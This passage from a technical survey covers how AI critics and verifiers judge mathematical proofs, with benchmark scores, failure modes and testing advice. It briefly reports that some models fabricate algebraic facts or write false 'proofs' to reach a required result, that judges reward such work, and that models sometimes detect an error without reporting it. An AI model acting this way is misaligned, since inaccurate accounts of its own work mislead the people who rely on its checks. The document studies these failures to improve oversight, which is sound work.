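A solver can also learn from a fixed judge that writes no text. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used a 26-billion-parameter model from their company, FuturixAI, to estimate the probability that an answer is correct. They used 1,024 labelled answers to *calibrate* these probabilities, so that about 80% of the answers given a probability of 0.8 should be correct.

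Training a 1.7-billion-parameter solver with this probability as the reward raised its accuracy on MATH500 from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for a solver whose reward came from the known answers. A random reward added only 0.65 points. The judge is about 15 times the size of the solver and can probably solve most of these problems itself, which may explain why it could replace the known answers.

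The judge was less reliable on problems that the solver usually failed. It gave answers to these problems an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. Training on these problems alone brought the solver to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% with the known answers, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The judge can also estimate where the first error is. If q(*k*) is the probability that step *k* of *n* contains it, and q(none) the probability that there is no error, the solver's expected progress is

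progress = q(none) + Σₖ q(*k*) · (*k* − 1)/*n*

Suppose the judge gives a five-step solution a 10% chance of being correct, a 60% chance of first going wrong at step 3, and a 30% chance of first going wrong at step 4. The progress is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.52. Agnihotri and Kapoor gave each wrong answer half its progress as partial credit, so that the solver could learn from problems it failed on every attempt. Training with this credit as well as the known answers gave 75.7% on MATH500, too close to 75.3% to show a clear benefit.

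The judge reached an F1 score of 77.2% at locating errors on ProcessBench, against 72.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B in the same comparison. However, it doesn't explain its verdicts, so it can replace a critic in training but not in human oversight.

### Using critiques to teach a solver

Written critiques can still help train a solver. *Distillation* trains a small student model to imitate a stronger teacher, and in one form the teacher evaluates each word of the student's own solutions. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that this works badly once the student has made a mistake, because the teacher often follows the mistaken reasoning.

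The researchers cut the student's wrong solutions at several points and had the teacher continue from each one. On problems the teacher could usually solve, it was right 82% of the time when it started from scratch, but only 29% of the time when it continued from near the end of the student's wrong solution. In the second case, 35% of its attempts ended with the student's wrong answer. Yet when asked to list errors, the teacher was about equally accurate whether or not it could continue successfully. Another model judged between 73% and 81% of the errors the teacher listed to be real. This suggests that a model can recognize a mistake that would otherwise mislead it, though it doesn't show how many errors the teacher missed.

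In their method, CriticOPD, the teacher sees the right answer and criticizes the wrong solution, and the student rewrites the solution from the last error onwards. The teacher then evaluates the rewrite with the critique in view, while the student learns to produce it without the critique. A 1.7-billion-parameter student trained this way averaged 54.7% accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 50.1% with ordinary distillation.

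The researchers also varied what the student was given while rewriting. Removing the right answer lowered the average by 0.85 points. Keeping the right answer but removing the critique lowered it by 5.9 points, probably because the student learned to state answers without deriving them. Replacing both with a generic comment lowered it by only 1.46 points, so much of the gain may come from having the student try again rather than from the details of the critique.

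## Measuring how well a critic finds errors in competition-level solutions

The same critic can do much better on one task than another. When Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5 check the solutions in Hard2Verify, it scored 89.7% at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but only 70.6% at identifying the first wrong step. Interpreting a published score therefore requires knowing which task it measures and whose solutions the critic checked.

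### True positives and true negatives

Papers on critics usually treat a valid solution as the "positive" case and report two rates:

- The **true positive rate** (TPR) is the share of valid solutions that the critic accepts. The rest are false alarms.
- The **true negative rate** (TNR) is the share of flawed solutions that the critic rejects. The rest are misses.

A "positive" here is a correct solution, unlike in medical testing, where a positive result means the test found a problem. If a benchmark asks for the first error, a flawed solution counts as a true negative in the TNR only when the critic identifies the right step.

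Some papers report *balanced accuracy*, the ordinary average of the two rates, instead of the F1 score. A critic that accepts everything has a balanced accuracy of 50%, so a score of 60% is only slightly better than having no critic.

Weak critics tend to accept everything. In Pandit and colleagues' ranking of critics from strongest to weakest, the TNR falls almost to zero while the TPR rises almost to 100%. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had a balanced accuracy of 49.4% and an F1 score of 2.5% at identifying the first error, which implies that it accepted about 98% of the correct solutions and located about 1% of the errors.

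A critic's score also depends on how success is defined. Suppose steps 4, 5 and 6 of a six-step proof are wrong and a critic flags only steps 5 and 6. It has correctly rejected the proof and labelled five of the six steps correctly. But it gets no credit on a test that requires it to identify the first error, or on one that requires every label to be right.

### The main test sets

| Test set | Solutions | Who or what labelled them | What the critic has to get right |
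|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 3,400, by Qwen and Llama models from 2024 or earlier | Experts with doctoral-level training | The first error |
| Hard2Verify | 200 (1,860 steps), by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 | Mathematicians, most with graduate training | Each step, the whole solution or the first error |
| IMO-GradingBench | 1,000, by Google DeepMind's internal models | Human experts | The grade |
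| VerifierBench | 888 university-level proofs, by various models | Experts with doctoral-level training | The verdict on the proof, and the reason |
| LeanPRM-Bench | 200, by Claude models | Lean and a second model | Every step label |

**Hard2Verify** uses 80 problems from ten olympiads, all from 2024 or later. Annotators with the official solutions spent more than 500 hours labelling the steps, including three rounds of review, and marked 42% of them as wrong. About four-fifths of the solutions are to problems with no short final answer, so a critic can't do well just by remembering answers.

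Scores on Hard2Verify also depend on the prompt. Pandit and colleagues either asked the critic for the first error directly, or asked it to label every step and took the first one marked wrong. Labelling every step raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score from 52.5% to 62.8%, but lowered the score of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B from 45.2% to 33.6%. They recommend trying both prompts with each critic.

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduced **IMO-GradingBench**. Experts graded attempts at 30 difficult problems on the olympiad scale from 0 to 7. The benchmark groups the grades into four classes: correct (7), almost correct (4 to 6), partial (1 to 3) and incorrect (0). In 2025 the most accurate model, o3, chose the right class for 54.0% of the proofs. The grades don't show where an error is, so a critic can assign the right grade for the wrong reason.

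**VerifierBench** is the part of AdvancedMathBench that tests critics. Its annotators continued past the first error and distinguished *recoverable errors*, which a small correction can fix, from *fatal errors*, which break the argument. (An unrelated *VerifierBench* (2026) tests programs that language models write to check the work of AI agents.)

One of its proofs is meant to show that the circle has the shortest perimeter among curves enclosing a given area. Step 5 mixes up two sign conventions, which is easy to repair. Step 9 assumes without proof that a shortest curve exists, and so treats the circle as the answer. A test that labels only the first error would mark step 5, although the proof fails at step 9.

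**LeanPRM-Bench** is the strictest of the five, because a critic that mislabels a single step gets no credit for that proof. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues built it from 100 correct and 100 incorrect proofs. It has the same weakness as their training data, where audits suggested that many steps labelled wrong were sound.

### Scores in late 2026

In October 2026, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested four commercial models with the same instructions and averaged the results of three runs:

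| Model | ProcessBench (F1) | Hard2Verify (balanced accuracy) | IMO-GradingBench (balanced accuracy) | LeanPRM-Bench (every label right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7% | 86.0% | 85.4% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8% | 85.5% | 83.2% | 75.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9% | 83.1% | 80.7% | 71.7% |

The Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench columns measure only whether the critic accepts fully correct solutions and rejects the rest, not how often it locates the error. GPT-5 lost 19 points on Hard2Verify when it had to name the first error, and newer models may also lose many points. GPT-5's 89.7% for whole solutions is higher than any figure in the Hard2Verify column, but it came from a different prompt and settings, so it doesn't show that critics have become worse.

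Small differences in the table could be due to which solutions were chosen. With 200 solutions, a different selection could move a score of 86% by roughly five points either way. Repeated runs varied much less, but they reused the same solutions, so they don't measure this variation. GPT-5.6 Sol ran through OpenAI's Codex program, which adds its own instructions to the prompt. The comparison leaves out models released since it was made.

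### Why ProcessBench scores bunch near 85%

The three Claude models score within half a point of one another on ProcessBench but differ by up to five points on the other olympiad tests. Wrong labels in ProcessBench may limit how high they can score, but a critic that made no mistakes would score 84.7% only if about 20% of the labels on flawed solutions and 10% of those on correct ones were wrong.

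That seems too many, given that three experts had to agree on each label. It would also mean that o1-mini, an older model, beat a perfect critic when it scored 87.9% in 2024 with Zheng and colleagues' prompt. It is unlikely to have done so by making the same mistakes as the annotators.

The annotators' rule for what counts as an error probably explains part of the gap. The small model that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained on PRM800K scored 83.0% on ProcessBench, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, but 22 points below it on Hard2Verify. Stronger critics may lose credit on ProcessBench for objecting to gaps in reasoning that the annotators allowed.

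Part of the gap must also come from errors that the critics really do miss. To separate the causes, experts could reread the solutions on which several strong critics disagree with the label. They might find that the label is right and the critics share a mistake, since all four commercial models mislabelled the same 26 of the 200 proofs in LeanPRM-Bench.

One of these proofs, about a set of 1,985 whole numbers, relies on an induction argument that step 5 asserts but doesn't work out. Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1 missed this gap and accepted the whole proof. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol objected at step 6 rather than step 5, which would still have warned a reader.

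Another proof has to find two numbers at which a sum of quadratics is zero. It stops at step 19, after defining *S* as the sum of some coefficients, without finding either number. The label marks step 19 as wrong, and all four models accepted every step. The definition is harmless, so marking that particular step is a convention, but the models were still wrong to accept the whole proof because it is unfinished.

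For the strongest critics, then, a difference of a few points on ProcessBench is weak evidence of which one finds more errors. ProcessBench is still useful for checking whether a small or newly trained critic can find ordinary mistakes.

### How critics fail on VerifierBench

All 11 models and settings that Kong and colleagues tested accepted valid proofs at a higher rate than they rejected flawed ones, though for some the two rates were close. The last column is calculated from the published scores and explained below.

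| Model | Valid proofs accepted (TPR) | Flawed proofs rejected (TNR) | F1, verdict only | F1, reason also checked | Average credit for a correct rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.0% | 64.9% | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74.1% | 65.1% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 64.4% | 55.2% | 0.80 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 55.0% | 47.9% | 0.83 |
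| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 54.4% | 51.0% | 0.92 |

If these rates held in a collection where half the proofs were flawed, about 39% of the proofs that Opus 4.8 accepted would contain an error, compared with about 25% for GPT-5.5. Kong and colleagues traced nearly 90% of GPT-5.5's misses to faulty reasoning or an incomplete argument. GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example about a conventional omission or a choice of notation.

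These rates are probably worse than a critic would achieve on ordinary proofs. Kong and colleagues kept proofs on which another model had given inconsistent verdicts, which removed the easy cases. They also counted a proof as flawed if it had only a recoverable error, so some of the missed errors may be minor.

Scores fall when the critic's reasons must also be correct. GPT-5.5's score drops from 76.0% to 64.9%, and the lower score includes partial credit. A rejection earns 1 if it identifies all the relevant errors, 0.75 if it finds the fatal error but misses lesser ones or adds a few false ones, and 0.5 if its reasons match the experts' poorly. GPT-5.5's 55.1% on flawed proofs is therefore its average credit rather than the share whose errors it explained correctly.

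Dividing it by the 73.3% of flawed proofs that GPT-5.5 rejected gives the 0.75 in the table. That average could mean that nearly every correct rejection found the fatal error, or that about half were fully right and half had poor reasons. Publishing how many rejections fell into each group would be more useful for human oversight.

Opus 4.8 missed most of the flawed proofs, but the last column shows that when it did reject one, its reasons matched the experts' better than GPT-5.5's did. The F1 scores don't capture this difference. Opus 4.8 may object only to the clearer errors. A reader with little time might prefer its critiques, but its approval is weak evidence that a proof is correct.

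Skill at writing proofs is a poor guide to choosing a critic. On 31 doctoral-level problems, models that wrote more correct proofs usually rejected more flawed proofs when grading (a rank correlation of 0.78, where 1 means the two rankings are identical). But they tended to accept fewer valid proofs, and the correlation between proof-writing skill and overall F1 score was only 0.21. GPT-5.5 wrote more correct proofs than any other model but accepted only 53% of the valid proofs it graded.

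### How a test can mislead

**A reference solution makes the task easier.** Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave critics a correct proof along with each of 200 attempts from IMO-GradingBench. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human pass or fail decision 87.5% of the time at a total cost of $0.32, and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed 85.5% of the time at a total cost of $32.45. Grayzel contrasts this with a study that gave no reference solutions, in which low-cost models were about 10% less accurate than the leading ones. The reference seems to supply some of the mathematics that a critic would otherwise have to work out, so these results don't apply to checking a new proof.

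In the same experiment, marking every proof as failed would have agreed with the human decisions 71.5% of the time, so a test needs a simple baseline like this for comparison. Rankings can also be unstable. GPT-OSS-120B led on the 200 proofs, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash beat it by 87.3% to 84.2% on all 1,000.

**Averages can hide errors on individual proofs.** Luong and colleagues also built a grader that is given a reference solution and marking guidelines. Its average grade for each model correlated at 0.93 or higher with the experts' average. This is a good result for ranking models over 30 problems, because generous and harsh grades partly cancel out, but it doesn't show that the grade for any one proof is reliable. Luong and colleagues recommend that people verify individual results.

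**Older solvers make errors that are easier to catch.** Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, scored 78.3% on ProcessBench but 37.3% on the same task in Hard2Verify. Hard2Verify uses newer solvers, but it also has harder problems and a stricter rule, so the solvers account for only part of the drop. More direct evidence comes from within Hard2Verify, where GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught errors more easily in Sonnet 4's solutions than in those of the two stronger solvers.

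**A critic may overlook its own mistakes.** Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the smallest share of errors in its own solutions. Repeating the check may not help. *TCS-BENCH* (2026) reports that, on research problems in theoretical computer science, when Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted its own proof, its repeated checks were unanimous 93.4% of the time. Critiques by other models separated correct and incorrect proofs well.

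**The critic may have seen the problem.** Luong and colleagues warn that future models will probably train on the problems and solutions they published. They saw a possible sign of this in proof writing, where Grok 4 Heavy earned 76.2% of the marks on problems from the 2025 US olympiad but 11.1% on newly written ones. A critic that remembers a solution can use it as a reference when grading. ProcessBench, Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench were all public before the four models in the October comparison came out.

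**Planted errors may not resemble natural ones.** In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) made 48 test proofs by inserting errors into correct solutions, each meant to lower the score by a certain number of marks. The tester can therefore choose each error's type and knows where it is. But the rest of the proof comes from a polished solution, whereas a model's own mistake often reflects a misunderstanding that affects several steps. Planted errors help show which types a critic misses, but natural errors give a better estimate of how many it will miss in use.

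### Fixing the number of false alarms in advance

Someone who knows how many false alarms they can tolerate can build that limit into the test. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* reports the share of flawed solutions that a critic rejects while rejecting at most 0%, 5% or 10% of valid ones. These are the results for gpt-oss-120b on Hard2Verify:

| Method | At most 0% false alarms | At most 5% | At most 10% |
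|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 0% | 54.4% | 54.4% |
| Voting | 60.9% | 69.2% | 75.6% |

A single verdict can't be made more or less strict later. If it rejects too many valid solutions, the only option is to accept every solution, which catches no errors. With several votes, the user can change how many objections it takes to reject a solution. Limiting false alarms also makes two critics easier to compare, because neither can improve its score by rejecting more valid solutions than the limit allows.

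### Testing a critic on one's own material

Public scores can help to choose two or three candidates. A small private test then shows how they perform on the work they will actually check:

1. **Collect recent solutions from the solver in use.** Include at least 50 flawed and 50 sound ones, with problems whose solutions aren't online. If a critic catches 40 of 50 errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. With 160 of 200, the range narrows to about 74% to 85%.
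2. **Write down what counts as an error.** Say how to treat justification gaps and mistakes that the solver later corrects, and give the same rule to the critic and the people labelling the solutions.
3. **Have two people label each solution independently.** They should record the first error, the first fatal error and the reason for each, without seeing the critic's output. Let them discuss disagreements, and set aside any solution on which they still disagree.
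4. **Match the conditions of use.** Provide a reference solution only if one will normally be available. Try different prompts and rejection rules on one part of the collection, then test the chosen version on the rest, keeping all solutions to the same problem in the same part.
5. **Run the critic at least three times.** Report the TPR and TNR separately, along with how often it names the right step, and compare the results with accepting everything and rejecting everything.
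6. **Read the critiques of rejected solutions.** Count how many give a real error and a correct reason. Another model can help by comparing them with the labellers' notes, but a person should check a sample.
7. **Review every disagreement with the labels.** Sort them into wrong labels, differences over the rule and real mistakes by the critic. Correct the wrong labels for all the critics under test, then calculate the scores again.

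## Subtle logical errors that critics miss

Anyone who relies on a critic's approval needs to know which kinds of error it misses, and its overall score doesn't show this. Arithmetic errors are easy to catch because the critic can redo the calculation, but many logical errors involve nothing to recalculate. Each sentence may look right on its own, while the fault lies in how one sentence depends on another or in something the author left out.

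### Six kinds of error

These short examples are simpler than anything a strong critic would miss, but longer proofs can hide the same faults.

- **An unjustified assumption.** "Let *N* be the largest positive whole number. If *N* > 1, then *N*² > *N*, which is impossible. So *N* = 1." The algebra is correct, but there is no largest whole number.
- **A missing case.** "For every prime *p*, 24 divides *p*² − 1. Since *p* is odd, *p* − 1 and *p* + 1 are consecutive even numbers, so 8 divides their product. One of *p* − 1, *p* and *p* + 1 is a multiple of 3, and it can't be *p*." The argument works from 5 onwards. It fails for *p* = 2, which isn't odd, and for *p* = 3, which is a multiple of 3.
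- **A theorem whose conditions fail.** "By the Chinese remainder theorem, some whole number leaves remainder 1 on division by 4 and remainder 2 on division by 6." The theorem requires divisors with no common factor. Here the number would have to be both odd and even.
- **A circular argument.** "To find the limit of sin *x*/*x* as *x* approaches 0, differentiate the top and bottom. This gives cos 0 = 1." The answer is right, but the usual proof that the derivative of sin *x* is cos *x* already uses this limit.
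- **A swapped quantifier.** "For each *x* between 0 and 1, some power *xⁿ* is below 0.01. So some *n* makes *xⁿ* less than 0.01 for every such *x*." The first sentence lets *n* depend on *x* and the second doesn't. With *n* = 1,000, *x* = 0.9999 still gives about 0.90.
- **A lemma used beyond what the author proved.** A solution proves by induction that (1 + *x*)ⁿ ≥ 1 + *nx* for positive whole numbers *n* and *x* ≥ −1, then uses it with *n* = ½. At *x* = 3 this would give 2 ≥ 2.5.

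Five of the six errors have a counterexample that a reader can check in seconds. The circular argument has none because its conclusion is true, so a critic can find the fault only by tracing what each step depends on.

### Which kinds get through

Kong and colleagues sorted the flawed proofs that two critics had accepted in VerifierBench. They also sorted the failed proofs that the same two models had written themselves. They used four main categories:

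- **Strategy errors** misread the problem or aim at the wrong goal.
- **Assumption errors** include unsupported premises and misapplied theorems.
- **Reasoning errors** include logical leaps, circular arguments, false claims and miscalculations.
- **Structural errors** are incomplete arguments and wrong references to earlier steps.

| Kind of error | GPT-5.5, proofs it failed to write (94) | GPT-5.5, flawed proofs it accepted (112) | Intern-S2, proofs it failed to write (177) | Intern-S2, flawed proofs it accepted (251) |
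|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | 43.6% | 9.8% | 27.1% | 13.5% |
| Assumption | 12.8% | 0.9% | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| Reasoning | 27.7% | 66.1% | 45.8% | 60.6% |
| Structural | 2.1% | 22.3% | 10.2% | 23.5% |
| Other | 13.8% | 0.9% | 7.3% | 0.4% |

These figures are shares of the misses. Miss rates can't be calculated because the table doesn't show how many flawed proofs of each kind the critics read. But if the flawed proofs in the test had roughly the same mix of errors as the models' own failures, the critics caught most misapplied theorems and wrong strategies but missed many incomplete arguments. Only one of GPT-5.5's 112 misses was an assumption error, while 25 were structural. The reasoning category is too broad to be much help, since it includes both circular arguments and wrong sums.

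*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives a finer breakdown, but for older models. It used GPT-4o to rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K so that each contained a particular kind of error. The test has 6,216 problems, with solutions averaging 13.4 steps. Volunteers checked a tenth of the items and found over 92% of the changes correct and reasonable. The table gives average scores for four commercial models from 2024 and for people. The score combines performance on wrong steps with performance on correct ones, and random guessing gets 50.

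| What the solution contains | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| A missing condition or premise | 61.6 | 81.6 |
| Reasoning that loops back to an earlier step | 62.0 | 81.7 |
| An unnecessary step | 64.6 | 80.2 |
| A subtly altered statement that looks correct | 65.6 | 82.1 |
| A step that contradicts another step | 68.6 | 85.0 |
| A rule that is valid only in other settings | 70.4 | 81.3 |
| A false statement made with great confidence | 70.7 | 86.1 |
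| A plain false statement | 72.4 | 84.8 |
| No error, but an alternative method | 99.3 | 96.2 |

The models did worst when something was missing. Among the errors, they did best when a step was plainly false. People's scores varied much less across the categories. The low score for loops is weaker evidence that models miss circular arguments than it seems, because Song and colleagues treat a loop as a form of redundancy. A solution that returns to an earlier step may repeat itself without assuming what it has to prove.

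The models were also more likely to accept a wrong step than to reject a correct one. GPT-4o correctly labelled 83% of correct steps and 58% of wrong steps. For a Gemini 2.0 model that reasons before answering, the figures were 89% and 50%.

### Flaws planted in harder proofs

Ospanov and colleagues planted mostly logical faults in Trojan-Bench, the set of 48 altered solutions to the 2025 US olympiad. They list 27 logical gaps, 18 misapplied theorems, 12 conceptual errors, 6 incomplete justifications and only 8 computational slips. Models then graded each solution from 0 to 7, either with a reference solution and marking scheme or with neither.

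The table shows how closely each model agreed with the expert grades (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) and how many marks too generous (+) or too harsh (−) it was on average. The two expert annotators' agreement with each other was 0.76.

| Model | Agreement, with reference | Marks too high or low | Agreement, without reference | Marks too high or low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 0.63 | −0.62 | 0.40 | −1.41 |
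| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, without reasoning | 0.23 | +2.06 | 0.07 | −2.51 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | +0.96 | 0.44 | −0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.47 | +1.37 | 0.37 | +1.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | +3.06 | 0.04 | +0.80 |

Most of the models graded too generously when they had the marking scheme. Ospanov and colleagues suggest that smaller models treat the scheme as a list of phrases to look for and award most of the marks on each line. An altered proof still contains nearly all of those phrases because it began as the official solution. Without the scheme, GPT-5 became too harsh on the same proofs.

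Grades measure detection only indirectly, because a model may detect a flaw but deduct too few marks. The test covers only six problems, and stronger models have appeared since.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MathCoPilot*, a system that helps mathematicians build proofs, tried a much smaller test with research-level material. They wrote polished but wrong proofs of two theorems about numerical methods for differential equations:

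- One proof starts from an identity that holds for functions made of polynomial pieces. It extends the identity to all functions, then applies it to the difference between the exact and approximate solutions, which generally isn't made of polynomial pieces.
- The other applies a theorem about linear functions to *F*(*w*), the size of an approximation error. Size isn't linear, since *F*(−*w*) = *F*(*w*), while a linear function would give −*F*(*w*).

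The first proof uses a result beyond what was proved, and the second applies a theorem whose conditions fail. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each rejected both proofs and identified the central flaw, which is encouraging because neither flaw shows up in a calculation. But with only four successes out of four, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 40%. The test also included no correct proofs, so it didn't measure how often the models raise false alarms.

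Planted flaws are probably easier to catch than natural ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) compares the two in a system that answers questions by querying a database. Among answers the system would otherwise have passed, it withheld 70% to 91% of those with planted errors that only a model could judge, depending on the kind of error. It withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model had produced naturally. The gap may be a different size for mathematical proofs, but there is little reason to expect natural errors to be easier to catch there.

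### Repeating the author's reasoning

A critic may miss an error because it checks the step by working through it in the same way and makes the same mistake. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The solution states that 7 + 2 + 20 = 30. The model approves the sum, then double-checks it by computing 7 + 2 = 9 and 9 + 20 = 30. Even when it double-checks, a critic can miss a simple arithmetic error if it follows the solution's wording closely.

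A flawed first step can also mislead a model that is solving the problem itself. Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, gave a 4-billion-parameter model a first step with one planted error. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model solved 41% of 100 problems from a clean start but only 19% of 100 problems that began with a flawed step. With training on flawed first steps, it solved 24% of the latter, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

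One flawed step gives each angle of a regular polygon with *n* sides as 180*n*/(*n* − 2) degrees, which inverts the correct fraction. A critic can substitute *n* = 7 into this formula, correctly calculate 252°, and miss the error. It would catch the error by asking whether the result is possible, since each angle must be less than 180°. Checking a step by a different method is therefore more useful than repeating the calculation.

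Ospanov and colleagues' method, MABGrader, makes a grader consider other views by having a model argue for each of the eight possible grades. The same model then judges how fair the arguments are, and the method gives more attention to grades that seem promising or uncertain. Compared with a majority vote of 16 ordinary grades, MABGrader raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with experts from 0.45 to 0.63 and reduced its overgrading from 1.38 marks to 0.34. DeepSeek-V4-Flash already agreed fairly well with experts and improved only from 0.64 to 0.66. The method needs a reference solution and marking scheme, so it can't check a new theorem.

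### Approving text that looks likely

A critic may also mistake familiar writing for sound reasoning. *Perplexity* measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. If the model gives the *T* words or word fragments of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p_T*, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*T*) · Σ ln *pₜ*)

A text in which every fragment has a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5. Lower perplexity means the text is closer to what the model would have written.

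In *Rectify Evaluation Preference*, Tian, Lu and colleagues (2025) had three small models solve the same competition problems. They kept 630 sets of three solutions that reached the same final answer, half of them right and half wrong. Each model then judged all the solutions. The table shows each model's leniency, measured as the share of wrong solutions it accepted minus the share of correct solutions it rejected.

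| Critic | Solutions by Qwen2-7B | Solutions by Llama-3.1-8B | Solutions by Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | +66 | +35 | +3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +17 | +18 | −30 |
| Mistral-7B | +87 | +81 | +86 |

Qwen's scores and accuracy together imply that it accepted about 72% of its own wrong solutions but only 33% of Mistral's, although both models gave the same wrong answers to the same problems. Tian and colleagues conclude that models favour their own work, but the table clearly supports this only for Qwen. Llama was about as lenient towards Qwen's solutions as towards its own, and Mistral accepted nearly everything. Llama and Qwen were both strictest with Mistral's solutions, which may have been less clear.

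The evidence on perplexity is more consistent. When the researchers divided the solutions into ten groups by perplexity, all three critics became less lenient as perplexity rose. This is a correlation, and harder problems could produce both unusual text and more rejections. Rewording the same solution to change its perplexity without changing the mathematics would be a stronger test.

If the explanation is right, it also helps account for the difference between slips and gaps, because a wrong sum leaves an unlikely number in the text, while a missing case adds no text that could look out of place.

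The remedy changes the critic's reinforcement learning. Tian and colleagues multiply the advantage of each critique by a weight based on the perplexity of the solution it judges:

- If the critique accepts the solution, the weight is the solution's perplexity divided by the average for similar cases.
- If the critique rejects the solution, the weight is the average divided by the solution's perplexity.

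If the average perplexity is 2, accepting a solution with a perplexity of 3 gets a weight of 1.5, and rejecting one with a perplexity of 1.5 gets a weight of about 1.33. Verdicts that go against the bias therefore count for more in training, whether they are right or wrong. The researchers report that this made the critics more balanced and more accurate than ordinary GRPO did. The method requires access to the model's probabilities and training, so users of a commercial critic can't apply it.

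### Trusting a correct conclusion

A right answer may also make a critic less likely to flag flawed steps. The clearest evidence is the earlier ScalePRM experiment, in which a checking model with access to the right answer tended to accept flawed steps in solutions that reached it. Math-Shepherd's scorer also missed nearly all the errors in solutions with right answers, but its training labels alone could explain that.

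Song and colleagues tested this less directly. They had seven scorers choose among eight solutions to each problem and found that how well a scorer chose was unrelated to how well it found wrong steps. Math-Shepherd's scorer was the worst at finding wrong steps but the second best at choosing. A scorer could choose well by recognizing plausible answers without following the argument. However, all seven chose correctly between 72.7% and 75.1% of the time, so their ranking at choosing may be mostly chance.

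Proofs could be the worst case, since the problem states the conclusion and every attempt ends with it. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a guide to using AI agents in economic theory, cites the benchmark QEDBench, in which model judges rewarded solvers that made up algebraic facts to reach the required result, giving some false derivations nearly full marks. The guide also cites BrokenMath, a benchmark of theorems that researchers altered to make them false. The best model of 2025 still wrote "proofs" of them about 29% of the time.

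None of these results isolates the effect. A cleaner experiment would pair the same flawed step with two continuations, one reaching the right answer and the other a wrong one, and compare how often critics flag the step in each case.

### Filling in what the author left out

A capable critic can often fill in a missing argument, and may then judge the proof as if the argument were there. This would explain why structural errors make up a larger share of the errors critics miss than of the errors models make. It is also consistent with all four commercial models accepting the unfinished LeanPRM-Bench proof in October 2026.

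Phan and colleagues found something similar in reasoning models. They planted an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, in the reasoning and let the model continue. In 55% to 78% of cases on school arithmetic, three DeepSeek models reached a wrong conclusion in their reasoning without correcting the error, but still gave the right final answer. They openly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B made open corrections more often, in 42.7% of cases, and silent ones in another 20.1%.

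The effect persisted on newly written problems, so memory of published answers doesn't explain it. It also persisted when the researchers hid the question, so the models weren't simply solving the problem again.

To see what changes inside the model, the researchers took 1,000 questions and compared internal activations from runs with a planted error and runs without one, using only runs that ended in the right answer. The average difference is a list of numbers that they call the *critique vector*:

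*v* = average of (activations with the error − activations without it)

The words most closely associated with this vector include "wrongly", "Nope" and "Wait". Adding the vector to a model's activations during critique raised the share of ProcessBench errors that the model located by about 5 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share. With the vector added, the DeepSeek model that had twice accepted 9 + 20 = 30 identified the correct sum as 29.

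So a model can sometimes detect an error without reporting it, which matches the gap between knowledge and critiques that Saunders and colleagues found in 2022. But this only partly explains missed subtle errors, because the planted mistakes were simple arithmetic errors and the models rarely recovered from their own natural mistakes. Without planted errors, the models reached a right answer after wrong reasoning on fewer than 2% of the problems.

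### False alarms and stricter instructions

A critic that catches more errors usually also rejects more correct work. Kong and colleagues found that Intern-S2 wrongly rejected only 17 valid proofs while GPT-5.5 rejected 95, but Intern-S2 accepted more than twice as many flawed proofs as GPT-5.5.

Unwritten conventions are a common source of false alarms. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tests a strict checker on 21 proofs and reports that models often mistake harmless specialist notation for an error. It suggests having the checker ask an expert about conventions it can't resolve. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) finds a similar pattern when models compare problems in ordinary language with their Lean translations. The models found most mismatches but flagged so many sound translations that people had to sort through the results.

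In Phan and colleagues' experiments, adding the critique vector to Qwen3-4B's internal activations made the model accept slightly fewer correct solutions.

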